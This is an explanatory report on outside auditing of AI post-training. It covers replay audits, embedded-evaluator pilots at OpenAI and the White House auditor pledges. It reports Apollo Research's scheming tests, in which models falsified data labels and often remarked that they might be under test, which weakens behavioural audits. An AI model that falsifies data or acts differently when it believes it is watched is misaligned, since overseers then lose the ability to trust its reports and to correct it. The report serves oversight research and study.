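Behavioural audits have a different weakness because models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* summarises its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41 to 51 percent of samples, Astra said that it might be in a test, and Apollo had only three days for the testing. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

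Replay avoids this problem because the auditors recompute the model's weights and don't rely on its behaviour. But a behavioural audit might reveal a flaw that replay would reproduce without flagging, such as a loyalty in the base checkpoint or an unwanted behaviour that the model learned by accident.

### Outside auditing in late 2026

Most outside testing used to happen shortly before release, on the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's, and to report publicly. According to Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside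 evaluators this kind of access to training, testing and deployment.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around claims that the developer makes and the evaluators try to verify or disprove. It lists four claims, and the first is that training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers. A replay audit could use the same format. Its main claim would be that the deployed weights result from applying the approved recipe to a particular base checkpoint and the sealed inputs. The auditors could then list separately the evidence for the base checkpoint and for each kind of input.

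OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months inside OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment tests for post-training. Goodfire will study how models work internally during training.

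METR's part is the closest to an audit of post-training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. METR will be able to sample checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run. The quoted terms do not mention re-running any training, either by the assessors or by OpenAI as a security check. METR could therefore find a suspicious rollout, but it would have to trust OpenAI's claim that the rollouts it sees are the ones that trained the model.

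The terms also limit what the assessors can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Replay results might be easier to publish, because a list of matching hashes reveals almost nothing about how a company trains its models.

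Critics consider the access too narrow. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot's access as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. An auditor with such limited access could not replay a run, because replaying one requires the complete log.

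Apollo Research has also proposed a broader practice called a training-run assessment, in which outsiders examine how post-training shaped a model. They would test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data and rollouts, and review the decisions the developer made during the run. In *All Science Papers*, Apollo argues that a third party could study sensitive material and publish only its conclusion, and that outside groups could build expertise by working with several developers.

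These assessments are designed to find scheming that emerges during training, rather than tampering by an insider, but they would complement replay well. Replay could confirm that the assessors received the real checkpoints and data. A review of decisions could show why the developer added a dataset or went back to an earlier checkpoint, which replay can't show. The assessors could also start during training, so their work need not delay a release.

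Outside auditors will soon be more common. In an agreement with the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each promised to set up its own safety team and bring in an outside auditor before the end of 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters in The Jerusalem Post, December 2026). They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

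The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is a different problem from an employee changing a model's aims. A company could still ask its auditor to check for tampering, but the auditor can replay only the runs that the company has fully logged.
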